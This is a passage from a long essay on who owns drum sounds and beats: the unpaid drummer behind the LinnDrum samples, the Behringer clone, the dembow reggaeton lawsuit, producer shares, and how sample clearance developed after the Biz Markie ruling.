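Other musicians gave sounds on different terms. Linn told Sound On Sound that he got many good samples from top players who wanted their own drums on chips and let him add the sounds to his company's library. This seems to have been barter, with the custom chip as at least part of what the player received. It was a reasonable bargain for an established drummer with a recognisable sound and his own LM-1, but not much use to a player who needed the work.

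Wood does not seem to have received a credit either. Linn's brochures advertised "real drums", but the guesses about Gadd and Porcaro could hardly have lasted nearly forty years if the machine or its manual had named the man who played them. On records made with the machine, any drum credit would go to whoever had programmed it. The MIDI Association mentions a Leon Russell album that has no drummer and credits Linn for drums.

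The description that Matrixsynth reposted calls Wood "technically one of most prominently featured drummers of all time". The "technically" is needed because Wood did not make up the beats on those records, and sometimes little of his tone survived. Linn says Prince, for example, detuned the drums until they no longer sounded like drums. But a programmer with an LM-1 could make a convincing record largely because its snare sounded like a good drummer hitting a good snare. Linn (2025) seems to agree, writing in *Roger's thoughts on the Behringer "LmDrum"* that the value in the old sounds is probably due more to Wood, and to the artists who made them famous, than to himself.

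### Players who were not told

Wood presumably knew why Linn wanted a single snare hit, but some players in the 1980s did not know what their recordings were for. Abramson cites a 1985 Los Angeles Times report about a secretly sampled player who said he would have turned down the job if he had known its purpose.

Abramson thought a musician could sue for fraud if the person hiring him misrepresented the purpose of a session. That remedy looks weak in practice. A producer who says nothing about the purpose has told no obvious lie. The musician also has to discover the reuse, and one trumpet note on someone else's record is hard to recognise. He would then have to show what he had lost, and the producer could answer that he would never have booked a trumpeter for the later record.

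One of the incidents involved Jan Hammer's theme for the television series *Miami Vice*, which reached number one on the Billboard Hot 100 and won two Grammys, according to a Sound On Sound profile of him. Abramson, relying on a 1987 law article, reports that the theme used a percussionist's sounds that had been sampled without his permission, but doesn't name the percussionist. David Earle Johnson, a percussionist, had made much of his early work with Hammer. An acquaintance of Johnson's recalls on Local Music Scene SC, a South Carolina music site, that Johnson and Hammer parted ways because Hammer sampled Johnson's drum sounds and used them in the theme.

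The acquaintance also refers to a court case. If Johnson did sue, the case probably ended without a ruling on sampling. Abramson reviewed the American decisions on sampling up to 1999 and found four, the earliest from 1991, and none concerns *Miami Vice*. The rest of the story comes from a friend's memory of one side, and Hammer may have understood their arrangement quite differently. Two musicians who record together for years can easily end up with tapes of each other's playing and no agreement about how either may use them.

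### A fee or a share

Linn's machines also helped make drum sounds a separate product. The National Music Centre notes that the LinnDrum, a cheaper model released in 1982, had fifteen sounds, now including cymbals, on chips that owners could swap for others. Later sample libraries came on disc, and some sold on the drummer's name. Mick Fleetwood of Fleetwood Mac is the only performer on *Total Drumming*, a 2002 collection of more than 800 loops and samples, and a limited edition included a booklet he had signed. Clyde Stubblefield, the drummer on "Funky Drummer", released his own sample CD, according to MusicRadar. Famous drummers like these can bargain for a credit and a share of sales far more easily than an unknown drummer playing single notes for a manufacturer.

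The simplest contract for a drummer recorded for a drum machine is a buy-out, a single payment with nothing owed for later use. A manufacturer that has not signed the Sound Recording Labor Agreement does not have to pay union scale. For comparison, a musician working alone under the agreement earns double scale, or $976.58 for three hours, which is long enough to record a whole kit.

A royalty would have had a very different result for Wood. In a January 2025 interview with Attack Magazine, Linn gave rough sales figures of about 500 LM-1s and somewhat fewer than 5,000 LinnDrums. At list prices of about $5,000 and $3,000, those sales come to around $17 million. If Linn had promised his players 1% of the list price, they would have shared about $170,000, most of it from the LinnDrum.

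A royalty looks better in hindsight than it would have in 1979, when Linn was in his early twenties and had a prototype in a cardboard box. A sensible session player might have preferred cash. Linn Electronics failed in 1986, so a player still waiting for royalties could have become an unpaid creditor. A royalty on machine sales would also have given Wood nothing from the records made with the machines. A manufacturer could argue that a drum sound is like a guitar, whose maker gets no share of a guitarist's hits. That comparison fits Wood less well than it fits the manufacturer, because people bought the machine to avoid hiring a drummer like him.

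A royalty would also be hard to divide fairly among several players. One player might have supplied the snare, which is on nearly every song, and another the cabasa, a shaker that many users never touch. An equal payment for each sound would favour the cabasa player. Payment by use would be fairer, but a LinnDrum could not report to its maker which sounds people used.

The scope of a player's permission can matter as much as the payment. If she sells all rights in all media, the owner can presumably put the sounds into a new machine, or license them for training a generative AI model, without asking her again. If she allows their use only in one named instrument, she has a good argument that any other use needs a new agreement. A drummer in 1980 had little reason to consider this, because people didn't expect the sounds to outlast the machine.

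### The Behringer LM Drum

They did outlive it. Behringer's LM Drum sells for $399, and MusicRadar's *I'd have preferred for Uli to ask my permission* describes it as essentially a clone of the LinnDrum. Behringer advertised it as capturing "the essence" of a hundred drum sounds of the 1980s, including Linn's. The company's founder, Uli Behringer, sent Linn one in August 2024, four months before the release.

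In his statement of 4 January 2025, Linn wrote that Behringer's machine copied the LinnDrum's colours, control layout and logo style, the sounds of three of his machines, and much of his sound circuit. It also reproduced what he called his bad ideas, such as letting users tune only the snare, toms and congas. The operating system was Behringer's own. Uli Behringer had never asked permission to copy the design or the sounds. In 2020 he had invited Linn to collaborate on a future machine, but Linn declined because of concerns about the company's past ethics and legal practices.

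Linn wrote that he had mixed feelings about the product, so MusicRadar's headline, which says he "slams" it, overstates his criticism. He said that companies often borrow from older products and that he had done so himself. His sounds were already all over the web, and he had never tried to stop that. He objected mainly to Behringer copying the sounds without asking, and he questioned whether this was ethical even if Behringer thought it was legal.

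His treatment of other copies fits that view. GForce Software, which makes IconDrum, a program that plays LinnDrum sounds, told him it would not release the program if he objected. It also offered him a royalty for his association with the product and perhaps for the LinnDrum name. He declined the royalty as insignificant and thought the LinnDrum name would mislead buyers because IconDrum has no sequencer, but he let the release go ahead. He also allows the use of his sounds in the Luma-1, a recreation of the LM-1 by his friend Joe Britt, who makes no money from it.

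Linn told Attack Magazine that an ethical company would ask his permission. By the same reasoning, it should also ask Wood, whom Linn credits more than himself for the sounds' value. Neither Linn's statement nor the two magazines' coverage mentions anyone asking Wood, and GForce offered the royalty to Linn.

### What the law protects

In American law, the sounds have the best claim to protection. Federal copyright covers sound recordings made since 15 February 1972, which includes everything Linn sampled, but it only stops people from duplicating the recording itself. Behringer could lawfully have hired a drummer to record a stroke on a similar snare that nobody could tell from Wood's. If it copied the data from Linn's chips or from copies of them, it could have infringed, although a single drum hit may contain too little original work to be protected. In 1999, Abramson found that lawyers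 still disagreed about whether copying one or two notes from a recording could infringe. Courts later considered that question in cases about samples taken from records.

It is also uncertain who would own such a copyright. Linn calls them "my sounds", and because he made the recordings, he has a reasonable claim to be an author of them, as does the drummer. Under American law, a freelance player's rights pass to someone else only through a signed document, and a freelancer's work can be made for hire only if there is a written agreement. If Linn and Wood never signed anything, which is plausible for an informal session between friends, Wood may have co-owned the recording of his snare. Any rights that belonged to Linn Electronics could have changed hands again when the company failed.

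The rest of the machine has less protection. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", so it does not cover the way a LinnDrum stores a pattern or triggers a sound. Patents could cover those methods, but any patent from 1982 expired long ago. A design patent on the front panel would also have expired, since design patents then lasted at most fourteen years. Copyright protects the look of a useful object only where its artistic features can be separated from its functional ones, and nearly everything on a panel of buttons and sliders is functional.

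Trademark protection has no fixed time limit, and it can cover a name or even a product's appearance if buyers associate it with one maker. But the rights depend on continued use, and Linn Electronics stopped making the LinnDrum in 1985. Behringer also avoided using the full name. GForce was willing to pay for the name, though Linn thought the offer was too low.

Linn could still have tried to make a legal claim over the sounds. He told Attack Magazine that he has not pursued people who copy them because "it's not fun", and that he would rather spend his time making instruments.

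## Who owns a programmed drum pattern: the dembow lawsuit

American copyright law treats a drum machine's patterns separately from its sounds. Someone can own a pattern only as part of a composition, and judges have long been reluctant to let anyone own a rhythm. The largest test is a lawsuit by the Jamaican producers Steely and Clevie, who say that the beat of their 1989 track "Fish Market" underlies about 1,800 reggaeton songs. A federal judge in California rejected their claim to the beat as a composition in September 2026, and on 4 December he refused to reconsider. Their claims that some artists copied the recording itself are still pending. By custom, beatmakers in hip-hop get more than the law gives them. When people make a record together, whoever made the beat can usually expect about half the songwriting.

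### From "Fish Market" to reggaeton

Wycliffe "Steely" Johnson and Cleveland "Clevie" Browne made "Fish Market", a dancehall riddim. Riddim is the Jamaican term for a backing track that several singers may use for different songs. Complete Music Update's *Judge says dispute over reggaeton's defining 'dembow riddim'* (2026) reports that the pair reused the beat on Shabba Ranks's "Dem Bow", which gave the rhythm its name. It also reports that Dennis Halliburton's "Pounder" used the beat, and that many reggaeton artists sampled or replayed a remix of that track.

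In 2021, Browne and Johnson's estate sued Bad Bunny, Drake, more than a hundred other artists and the three major labels. Music Business Worldwide's *Bad Bunny wins crucial reggaeton 'dembow' rhythm ruling* lists "Despacito" among the disputed songs and cites a Billboard report that hundreds of millions of dollars in damages were at stake. Much of that money depended on the composition claim, because a producer who programs the beat from scratch copies nobody's recording. The plaintiffs had a claim against such a producer's songs only if they owned the pattern itself.

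They describe it as having seven parts, listed in *Browne v. Donalds* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. A programmed kick, snare and hi-hat play a one-bar pattern, and a tambourine plays through the whole bar. A synthesised tom and a B-flat bass note both fall on beats one and three. Timbales, which are shallow metal drums, play a roll at the end of every second bar and otherwise improvise.

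### The beat in sixteen steps

In *The Reggaeton Case Survives Again, And Nothing About It Got Better*, McBrearty (2026), a musicologist who works as an expert witness in copyright cases, argues that nobody can own the dembow beat. He describes its core as a habanera, the rhythm of the famous aria from Bizet's *Carmen*, over a kick drum on every beat. On a drum machine with four steps to the beat, a simplified version looks like this:

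| Part | Beat 1 | Beat 2 | Beat 3 | Beat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | X · · · | X · · · | X · · · | X · · · |
| Snare | · · · X | · · X · | · · · X | · · X · |
| Tom | X · · · | · · · · | X · · · | · · · · |
| Bass note | X · · · | · · · · | X · · · | · · · · |

The hi-hat and tambourine tap along with these parts, and the timbales come and go.

A kick on every beat is standard in dance music. The snare separates this beat from an ordinary rock beat, because it falls on steps 4, 7, 12 and 15 instead of 5 and 13. In the first half of the bar, kick and snare together sound on steps 1, 4, 5 and 7, which is the habanera, and the second half repeats it. So reggaeton's most recognisable feature is the one Steely and Clevie have the least claim to have invented.

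The tom and bass add no new timings, since the kick already sounds on steps 1 and 9. McBrearty objects to counting such doublings as separate elements. In his view, lawyers write one simple beat out on several staves, count each stave as an element, and then claim that nobody had ever combined so many. He is right about the timings, but the low tom and bass note make beats one and three audibly heavier than two and four.

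Stephen Doniger, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says no one has found the seven elements combined in any work before "Fish Market". This is a better argument than McBrearty allows. American copyright law requires a composer to work independently and show a little creativity, but the result doesn't have to be new. McBrearty concedes that the complete combination may be just barely original.

Each part the plaintiffs add to their claim makes it more original but leaves fewer songs that match it. A producer who keeps the kick and snare but drops the timbales, tambourine and tom has copied only a habanera rhythm. McBrearty says that for years he has invited anyone to name the song that copies "Fish Market" most closely, and that nobody has. The challenge is fair, but the court has so far considered only whether the beat is original, with comparison to other songs planned for later. McBrearty also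 wrongly predicted in 2023 that the case would soon go away.

### "Simply the tempo"

The classic statement against owning rhythm comes from *Northern Music v. King Record*, a 1952 case about two love ballads. Judge Ryan, who called himself a musical layman, wrote that rhythm "is simply the tempo in which the composition is written". He reasoned that there were only so many tempos and composers had long since used them all, so copyright could not protect rhythm by itself.

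Ryan had confused rhythm with tempo. Tempo is the speed of the music, while rhythm is the placing of the notes in time, so the grid above is the same rhythm at 90 beats a minute or 120. Cronin, in *105 F. Supp. 393 (S.D.N.Y. 1952)*, reprints the opinion and lists the remark among the judge's "misnomers". Elsewhere in the opinion Ryan used the word correctly when he found the "rhythmic pattern" of the two songs virtually identical and treated this as evidence of copying.

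Ryan didn't need the remark to decide the case, because he relied mainly on the melodies, which shared 16 notes in their first eight bars. Lawyers call such a remark dicta, and it does not bind later courts. Abramson doubts that Ryan was thinking of sophisticated rhythmic compositions such as the stage show *Stomp*, which is made almost entirely of percussion.

The remark did fit the way people registered songs at the time. The copy of the plaintiff's ballad filed with the Copyright Office in 1944 had only the melody line, and the harmony did not appear until the publisher issued sheet music in 1948. A dance-band drummer would have worked out his own part, so a songwriter who wanted to claim the beat would often have had no written record of it.

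Ryan's argument about scarcity works better for short patterns than for tempos. The kick and snare in the grid repeat every eight steps, and each step can hold a kick, a snare, both or neither, which allows 4⁸ (65,536) patterns. Most would be useless for dancing, and producers working independently will often choose the same few. A copyright in one of those few would block far more music than a copyright in a long melody.

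### When ordinary parts make an original whole

Courts allow copyright in an original selection and arrangement of ordinary parts. In *Feist*, a well-known 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court explained that a compiler can own an original way of choosing and arranging names and phone numbers, though not the names and numbers themselves. In a later case about glass jellyfish sculptures, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, added that the elements must be "numerous enough" and their arrangement original enough to make an original work. This protection is thin, so usually only a nearly identical copy infringes.

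In 2015 a New York court applied similar reasoning to a drum part. New Old Music Group owned the composition, but not the recording, of "Zimba Ku", a 1975 song by the band Black Heat. It claimed that Jessie J's "Price Tag" had copied only the drums. The one-bar part repeats throughout the song. It has sixteen hi-hat notes, five bass-drum notes (two on the first beat and three syncopated ones after it), a snare on beats two and four, and a soft extra snare stroke at the end. Both sides agreed that the two drum parts were virtually identical when written down.

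The defence found each element in earlier songs and cited three that it said contained all of them. Judge Ronnie Abrams did not think any of them matched. In one, the hi-hat opens twice at the end of the bar, while in "Zimba Ku" it stays closed. The other two, by the Jackson 5, use a tambourine instead of a hi-hat for the sixteen notes. She therefore refused to end the case before trial.

Cronin thought the ruling badly misguided and compared the musical content of the drum part to "the impatient tapping of a foot". His objection is strongest against the expert evidence on hi-hats, since many musicians would say that playing the same notes on a tambourine creates a new arrangement of the same beat. Abrams treated the choice of instrument as part of the composition. If she was right, a programmer who moves a row of hits from one drum sound to another is composing. That would help Steely and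 Clevie, whose seven parts differ more in sound than in timing, but a New York trial judge's ruling does not bind a judge in California.

### The rulings of 2026

Judge André Birotte Jr., who is hearing the dembow case, refused to dismiss it in May 2024, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Copyrighting a Genre*. On 1 July 2026 he declined to rule for either side on whether the beat was protectable. The two sides' experts disagreed about which elements the tracks contained and how commonplace those were, and he thought a jury should settle it. He would not let Browne give an expert opinion on the originality of his own work, but Browne could still testify about how he had made it.

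Two weeks later Bad Bunny and his label, Rimas, asked Birotte to reconsider. They argued that no expert could "testify a non-existent work into existence" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026), because the two-bar transcription in the complaint did not appear in any single work the plaintiffs owned.

Birotte agreed on 1 September. His order in *Cleveland Constantine Browne et al v. Rodney Sebastian Clark et al* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2026) relies heavily on the Ninth Circuit's 2020 decision that cleared Led Zeppelin of copying the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". The appeals court had held that calling scattered similarities a "combination" does not turn them into a selection and arrangement. Birotte reasoned that a plaintiff must first identify the work that contains the arrangement, because otherwise a jury would decide what the copyright covered before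 deciding whether it was valid. Steely and Clevie had instead kept referring to "Fish Market", "Dem Bow" and the remix "Pounder (Dub Mix II)" together.

The choice of work matters because the plaintiffs claim to own the composition and recording of "Fish Market", the composition of "Dem Bow", and the recording of the "Pounder" remix, but not the remix's composition. In *Judge Denies Reconsideration in Reggaeton Dembow Copyright Case*, Costa (2026) reports that a defence lawyer, Benjamin Akley, cited Browne's testimony that the remix joined two separate sections of "Fish Market". If the claimed combination first appeared in the remix, it belongs to a composition the plaintiffs don't claim to own.

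The plaintiffs' lawyer, Scott Burroughs, denied at the December hearing that they had built "some sort of Frankenstein". He said the transcription showed what was in the copy of "Fish Market" deposited with the Copyright Office. If so, they have a single work, and it is hard to see why a jury shouldn't hear about it. Birotte answered in September that the plaintiffs had said this clearly only in August, after the defence had been asking for years. He also held that they could not take parts of "Fish Market" out of context and rearrange them into a new pattern. The "Price Tag" plaintiff had avoided this problem by pointing to one repeated bar of one song.

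On 4 December, Birotte stood by his decision but acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit "may disagree". Metro Puerto Rico's *Bad Bunny y Daddy Yankee logran otra victoria judicial en defensa del reguetón* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs intend to appeal. The claims over copying from recordings remain, but they can succeed only against people who sampled a recording.

Birotte expressly did not decide whether the rhythmic elements were original, alone or together, so Costa goes too far in concluding that the pattern is outside composition law for now. McBrearty (2026), in *Baby step in the right direction for the Reggaeton Case*, welcomed the ruling but noted that it did not declare the beat unprotectable. Another open question is whether the beat has become a *scène à faire*, a feature so standard in its genre that nobody can own it. Losing on that ground would be harsh on the plaintiffs,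 because the copying they complain of helped to make the beat standard.

### Half the song for the beat

Hip-hop producers settled the matter differently among themselves. A producer typically finishes an instrumental track, called the beat, before a rapper writes words to it. The beat usually includes bass, chords or a melody as well as drums, and it may be all the music the song has. Songwriters had long tended to split a song equally between composer and lyricist, so the producer could claim the composer's half. Pop producers gained a similar position as more songwriters began writing melodies and words over finished tracks.

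Half is a starting point for bargaining, and there seems to be no published survey of what beat makers get. Two producers who made a beat together would normally split that half, and a singer who wrote a strong melody might hold out for more than the other half. On the invented track that earned $100,000 from streaming, the songwriter's and publisher's shares came to $15,000. A beat maker with half the composition would have $7,500, about fifteen times the session drummer's basic wage of $488.29, before dividing it with any publisher.

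Collaborators can set such a share in a signed agreement on percentages, often called a split sheet, whether or not a court would protect the drum pattern. Without one, American law generally gives co-writers equal shares, however much each contributed. But to count as a co-writer, a person usually has to contribute something that copyright could protect by itself, and a plain kick and snare might not qualify. A split sheet also binds only the people who sign it. Steely and Clevie had no such agreement with strangers who reprogrammed their beat decades later, so they needed a copyright.

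A session drummer who invents a part normally gets no share, even if her part fills the same sixteen steps as a programmed pattern. The usual justification is that the song existed before she arrived and another drummer could have played something else. This is convincing for a ballad, but much less so for a record people remember for its groove. She also has less bargaining power than a beat maker, who can hold back the file until the rapper agrees to terms. The label has the drummer's part as soon as she plays it.

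She could claim to be a co-writer, but she would generally have to show that the songwriter meant to share authorship with her, and a flat fee suggests he did not. Musicians' co-writing claims do sometimes reach trial. In *Tyler Armes v. Austin Richard Post et al* (2022), a judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California let Tyler Armes go to trial on his claim that he had co-written the music made in a session with the singer Post Malone.

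A programmer who takes a union session to add drums to a finished song gets a wage, but no share of the composition unless she negotiates one. If she had sold the same pattern as a beat before anyone wrote the song, she could have asked for half of the composition.

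## How sample clearance came to work

A producer who copies a beat from a record, instead of programming one, usually needs permission from the owners of both the song and the recording. No law sets the price, and either owner can refuse. In the 1980s many producers bought permission cheaply, while others released the record without it and waited to see whether anyone noticed. A New York judge's ruling against the rapper Biz Markie in December 1991 persuaded American record companies to clear samples before release. Songs with a dozen or more samples disappeared from the rap charts within two years of the ruling, though they were already in decline, and producers went on sampling in other ways.

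### Before 1991

Record companies were licensing samples well before the ruling. According to Abramson, they did so routinely for samples with melody or harmony but less often for drums alone, because it was hard to tell whether a drumbeat came from a record, or which one. An expert can often detect the copying, but an owner has to suspect it before hiring an expert. Some producers therefore negotiated only after an owner caught them. This was less risky with a snare pattern than with a chorus, which anyone who knew the song would recognise.

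Sample licences were cheap at first. *Pick Me Pick Me The New Copyright Lottery*, an article by the law firm McPherson LLP, puts most early licences at a one-time fee of $500 to $1,000. Hank Shocklee, one of Public Enemy's producers, said in an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *Public Enemy's history of copyright in hip hop* (2004) that buy-outs cost around $1,500 in the late 1980s and gradually rose to $7,500. Copyright owners then introduced "rollover rates", under which the fee is generally due again each time sales pass another agreed number. If a $7,500 fee rolled over every 100,000 copies, a record that sold 500,000 would cost its label $37,500 for one sample.

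The Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) shows how much sampling the old prices allowed. FindLaw reports that the album's producers paid about $250,000, or roughly $2,400 a song, to license all 105 songs they sampled. Kembrew McLeod, a scholar of sampling, says only that they cleared "a lot" of the samples. Someone later sued over the album, which fits McLeod's account slightly better.

### "Thou shalt not steal"

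Biz Markie's "Alone Again", on his 1991 album *I Need a Haircut*, used part of the music and three of the words from Gilbert O'Sullivan's recording of "Alone Again (Naturally)". Biz Markie's lawyers had sent a tape to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, and asked for consent. The label, Cold Chillin', released the album without receiving it. McLeish (2023) reports in *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner* that Biz Markie's attorney later said they had expected O'Sullivan to agree.

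Grand Upright Music, the company that held O'Sullivan's copyrights, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the use while the case continued. Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy granted it on 17 December 1991. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991) begins with the commandment "Thou shalt not steal". Since the defendants admitted the copying, he thought the only issue was who owned the copyrights. He considered the defendants' request for a licence the most persuasive evidence on that issue, because nobody would agree to pay for material without a valid copyright. That is a poor inference, since a cautious artist might offer to pay just to avoid a dispute, and it gave producers a reason not to ask for licences.

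The defendants argued that other rap artists were doing the same thing. Duffy replied that stating this argument was enough to refute it, and he referred the case to federal prosecutors for possible criminal charges. The two sides settled soon afterwards.

Duffy did not consider fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. American courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. Biz Markie could have argued that no one would buy a comic rapper's record instead of O'Sullivan's ballad, and O'Sullivan could have answered that the new song depended on the sample and that unlicensed copying destroys the market for licences. The defence might well have lost on fair use, but the opinion doesn't mention either side raising it. Duffy complained that the defence lawyers had not prepared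 properly, and they spent much of the hearing disputing O'Sullivan's paperwork.

Falstrom's *Thou Shalt Not Steal* (1994) criticised Duffy for creating a harsh rule without reasoning or precedent, and Abramson called the decision "egregious in its lack of analysis". The ruling was a trial judge's preliminary order, so it didn't bind other courts, and later judges looked much more closely at whether very short samples need permission. But record companies took the ruling as a sign that courts would presume any sample to be an infringement, and they could not ignore the possibility of prosecution.

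The clearance system existed before the ruling. Warner already had a department for obtaining clearances, and every defendant who testified knew that a sample needed one. The ruling made it riskier to release a record before the owners had replied.

### From the sample to the signed licence

Clearing a sample starts with finding the record company and the publisher or publishers that own the two copyrights. Willey (2014), in *A Call For Change in Copyright Law*, points out that owners may have sold their rights several times, and that proof of who holds them now can be hard to get. If the sampled record itself contains samples, the owners of those samples may have to agree too. Willey's example is Jay-Z's "Takeover", which used less than two seconds of KRS-One's voice. Jay-Z also had to license the samples in KRS-One's song, although none of them could be heard in his own.

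The artist typically hires a clearance house, a firm that negotiates with the owners for a fee. Most owners want to hear the new song before they agree, according to Danny Rubin, a clearance specialist whom Willey cites, so the producer has to make the track before she knows whether she can release it. If an owner then refuses or asks too much, she has to rebuild the song, possibly after the label has set a release date. Owners know this and can charge more for a finished record than for one the producer could still change.

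Abramson says the price depends mainly on how famous the two artists are, how successful the original song was, how long the sample is, and what it contributes to the new song. A recognisable hook costs more than a background drumbeat. Owners also worry about precedent. LaPolt and Tyler (2014), a music lawyer and her client Steven Tyler of Aerosmith, told the US government that a concession in one deal encourages the next buyer to demand it too.

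Owners license samples for a flat fee, a royalty on each copy sold or, for the composition, a share of the new song, and often combine these. An article by McPherson LLP reports that publishers generally take 15% to 50% of the new composition, and that the record company that owns the sampled recording typically receives an advance of $5,000 to $10,000 and between two and seven cents a copy. The article is undated and its prices come from a market that sold individual copies, so they are a better guide to how the deals work than to current rates.

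The artist usually bears the risk of an unlicensed sample, because recording contracts often require artists to indemnify the label, or cover its losses. In a letter that Duffy quoted, Biz Markie's lawyers told Cold Chillin' that any lawsuit would result from its decision to release the album early, and suggested that the label had perhaps expected Biz Markie to deal with the consequences. Their complaint was reasonable, because an artist who indemnifies a label may have little control over when the record comes out.

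Producers can avoid one of the two licences by hiring musicians to replay the passage. This replayed version, called an interpolation, needs permission only for the composition. Dr. Dre used interpolations extensively, partly because they let him control each instrument separately. Shocklee preferred the original recordings, whose compression and equalisation (adjustments to loudness and tone) gave them more punch. In an interview that Willey quotes, he said that a newly recorded guitar "hits more like a pillow than a piece of wood".

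### What one sample costs

Suppose a rapper and a beat maker build a single around one sample and sell 500,000 copies. The sampled record company charges four cents a copy, with $7,500 of that paid in advance, and the sampled publisher takes 30% of the new composition. If the composition earns nine cents a copy, or $45,000 in all, the sample costs them this much:

| Recipient | Terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
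| Sampled record company | 4 cents × 500,000 | $20,000 |
| Sampled publisher | 30% of $45,000 | $13,500 |
| Total | | $33,500 |

The advance makes sampling relatively expensive on a small release. If the single sold only 50,000 copies, the royalty would come to $2,000, but the record company would keep the $7,500 advance, or 15 cents a copy.

Without the sample, the rapper and beat maker would each have received $22,500, half of the $45,000. They could each give up half of the publisher's 30%, leaving each with $15,750. The rapper could also argue that the sample is part of the beat, so the publisher's share should come entirely out of the beat maker's half. The beat maker would then get $9,000 and the rapper $22,500.

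A plain drum break should cost less, since its owner would charge a lower royalty and the publisher might have no claim. At two cents a copy, it would still cost $10,000 on the same 500,000 copies, about ten times the $976.58 in union wages that a drummer or programmer earns for working a three-hour session alone. A producer who only needs a beat therefore has a strong financial reason to program it or hire someone.

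Shares of the composition are harder to agree on when a song has several samples, because each publisher negotiates separately. If three publishers ask for 50%, 35% and 25%, their claims add up to 110% of the song, leaving nothing for the rapper who wrote the words. At least one publisher has to accept less, and each would prefer the others to do so. Replaying the passages would save the recording royalties but wouldn't reduce the publishers' claims. If no publisher accepts less, the producer has to remove a sample.

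At 15% each, the low end of McPherson LLP's range, clearing seven samples would require giving up 105% of a composition. McLeish identified at least 23 samples in Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988), which would come to 345%. Some are snatches of speech or single sounds, for which a music publisher might get nothing, but the group could hardly have cleared the song on these terms.

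### The price of *Paul's Boutique*

The best-known estimates of how much such records would lose if their samples were cleared come from McLeod and DiCola's *Creative License*, a book based on interviews with more than a hundred musicians, lawyers and others. They priced the samples on two albums at roughly 2010 rates. Willey reports that Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* would have lost $4.47 per copy and *Paul's Boutique* $7.87. In an interview excerpted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive* (2011), McLeod put the total loss on *Paul's Boutique* at $20 million on sales of about 2.5 million copies, which is consistent with the per-copy figure (2.5 million times $7.87 is $19.7 million).

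Peter DiCola based the calculation on the number and type of samples on each record. The estimates assume that the label pays for its licences before release, so they could be too low for an artist who waits until an album is finished. They are probably too high as a prediction of spending, because no label would pay that much. It would ask the producers to drop most of the samples, or refuse to release the album. The $20 million therefore measures how far current prices are from making such a record possible, rather than an amount anyone would lose.

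FindLaw reports that the original licences cost $250,000, which suggests that the cost rose about eightyfold. But this compares a reported payment with a hypothetical loss, which also depends on what the label would have earned from each copy. The actual increase could be considerably smaller or larger and still make the album too expensive to make again.

### What happened to sampling

McLeish's study is the best evidence of how records changed. She selected about 50 hip-hop songs a year from the Billboard charts of 1988 to 1993 and identified their samples, mainly with WhoSampled, a user-compiled database. Earlier research had concentrated on critically admired groups such as Public Enemy and De La Soul. McLeish got a fairer picture of the genre by including pop acts such as MC Hammer and Vanilla Ice.

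The average number of samples per song peaked around 1989 or 1990 and then fell until 1993. The decline was steepest among the densest songs. One song in the 1990 selection had 17 samples. The highest count was 14 in 1991 and 11 in 1992, and by 1993 such dense songs had disappeared. Pop rap changed much less. DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince's 1988 hit "Parents Just Don't Understand", for example, had only two samples to begin with.

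Producers also chose different kinds of samples. Short sounds laid over the groove, such as a brass hit or one of James Brown's shouts, fell to about 7% of all samples in 1993, while loops that formed the groove rose to 59%. One would expect this shift once each sample had a substantial price, because a producer gets more from a loop that runs through the whole song than from a shout that occurs once. Interpolations also became more common, appearing in 60% of the songs by 1993.

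But the share of songs with no samples was lower in 1993 than in 1988. Clearance costs discouraged producers from using many samples in one song, but not from sampling altogether. The data may also overstate the decline. After 1991, producers had more reason to disguise uncleared samples, so WhoSampled's users may have missed more samples in the later records.

Duffy's ruling can't easily explain all of this. It came two weeks before the end of 1991, too late to affect that year's records, and the densest songs were already becoming rarer. Chuck D of Public Enemy has said that his group had to change its whole style by 1991 because defending against claims was too expensive. Rising prices and legal threats had evidently begun to discourage dense sampling before the ruling. Taste was changing too. McLeish notes that gangsta rap, with its slower tempos and smoother sound, was taking over the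 charts, and Public Enemy imitated it on a 1994 song with just four samples. She thinks the ruling played an important part but warns against treating it as the only cause.

Sampling has remained common since then. According to MusicTech's *How has sampling contributed to popular music in 2019*, between 15% and 25% of the songs in each year's top 100 over the previous decade contained samples, as did 59% of the top 100 albums of 2019. The figures come from Tracklib, which sells music for sampling and has an interest in showing that sampling is popular. Tracklib's *State of Sampling Report 2019* (2019) found that drum breaks made up only 3% of the samples on those albums, and said that most producers now program their own drums. The difference in cost could explain this, but so could better drum software and changes in style.

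Producers can avoid most of the negotiation by buying music from a catalogue whose owners have agreed to sampling in advance. The hip-hop historian Dan Charnas does not think this replaces sampling famous records. In WNYC Studios' *The Case For Legalizing Sampling*, he says producers use samples to refer to musical history, not simply because they need someone to play the drums.

### The case for a compulsory licence

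According to Abramson, several attempts to agree on a standard rate for samples had failed by 1999. The factors that affect the price suggest why. A rate low enough for a background drumbeat would be far too low for the hook of a famous song, and the hook's owner had no reason to accept it, so any voluntary scheme was likely to attract the owners of samples that few people wanted. A more detailed scale would have led to disputes over which category a sample belonged in. Norek, in *You Can't Sing without the Bling*, proposed four categories based partly on whether a sample was "qualitatively significant", which a buyer and seller would disagree about.

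Norek wanted a compulsory licence, under which anyone can use a work by paying a rate fixed by law. The United States already has one for cover versions. Musonomics' *No Compulsory Licensing for Remixes, Determines DoC Internet Task Force* explains that once someone has recorded a song, any artist can record it again at the legal rate, but anyone who wants to sample five seconds of the recording has to negotiate. A band could record the whole of "Alone Again (Naturally)" against O'Sullivan's wishes. The cover licence would not have helped Biz Markie even if he had hired a pianist instead of sampling the record, because a cover has to keep the song's fundamental character.

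A compulsory licence would let a producer know the price before she started work, and no single owner could block a song with ten samples. It would help independent artists most. Willey says they often lack contacts at publishing companies and can wait months for an answer. But a fixed rate would not by itself make using many samples affordable. Ten samples at four cents each would still cost 40 cents a copy, so the law would also need to cap the total and divide it among the owners.

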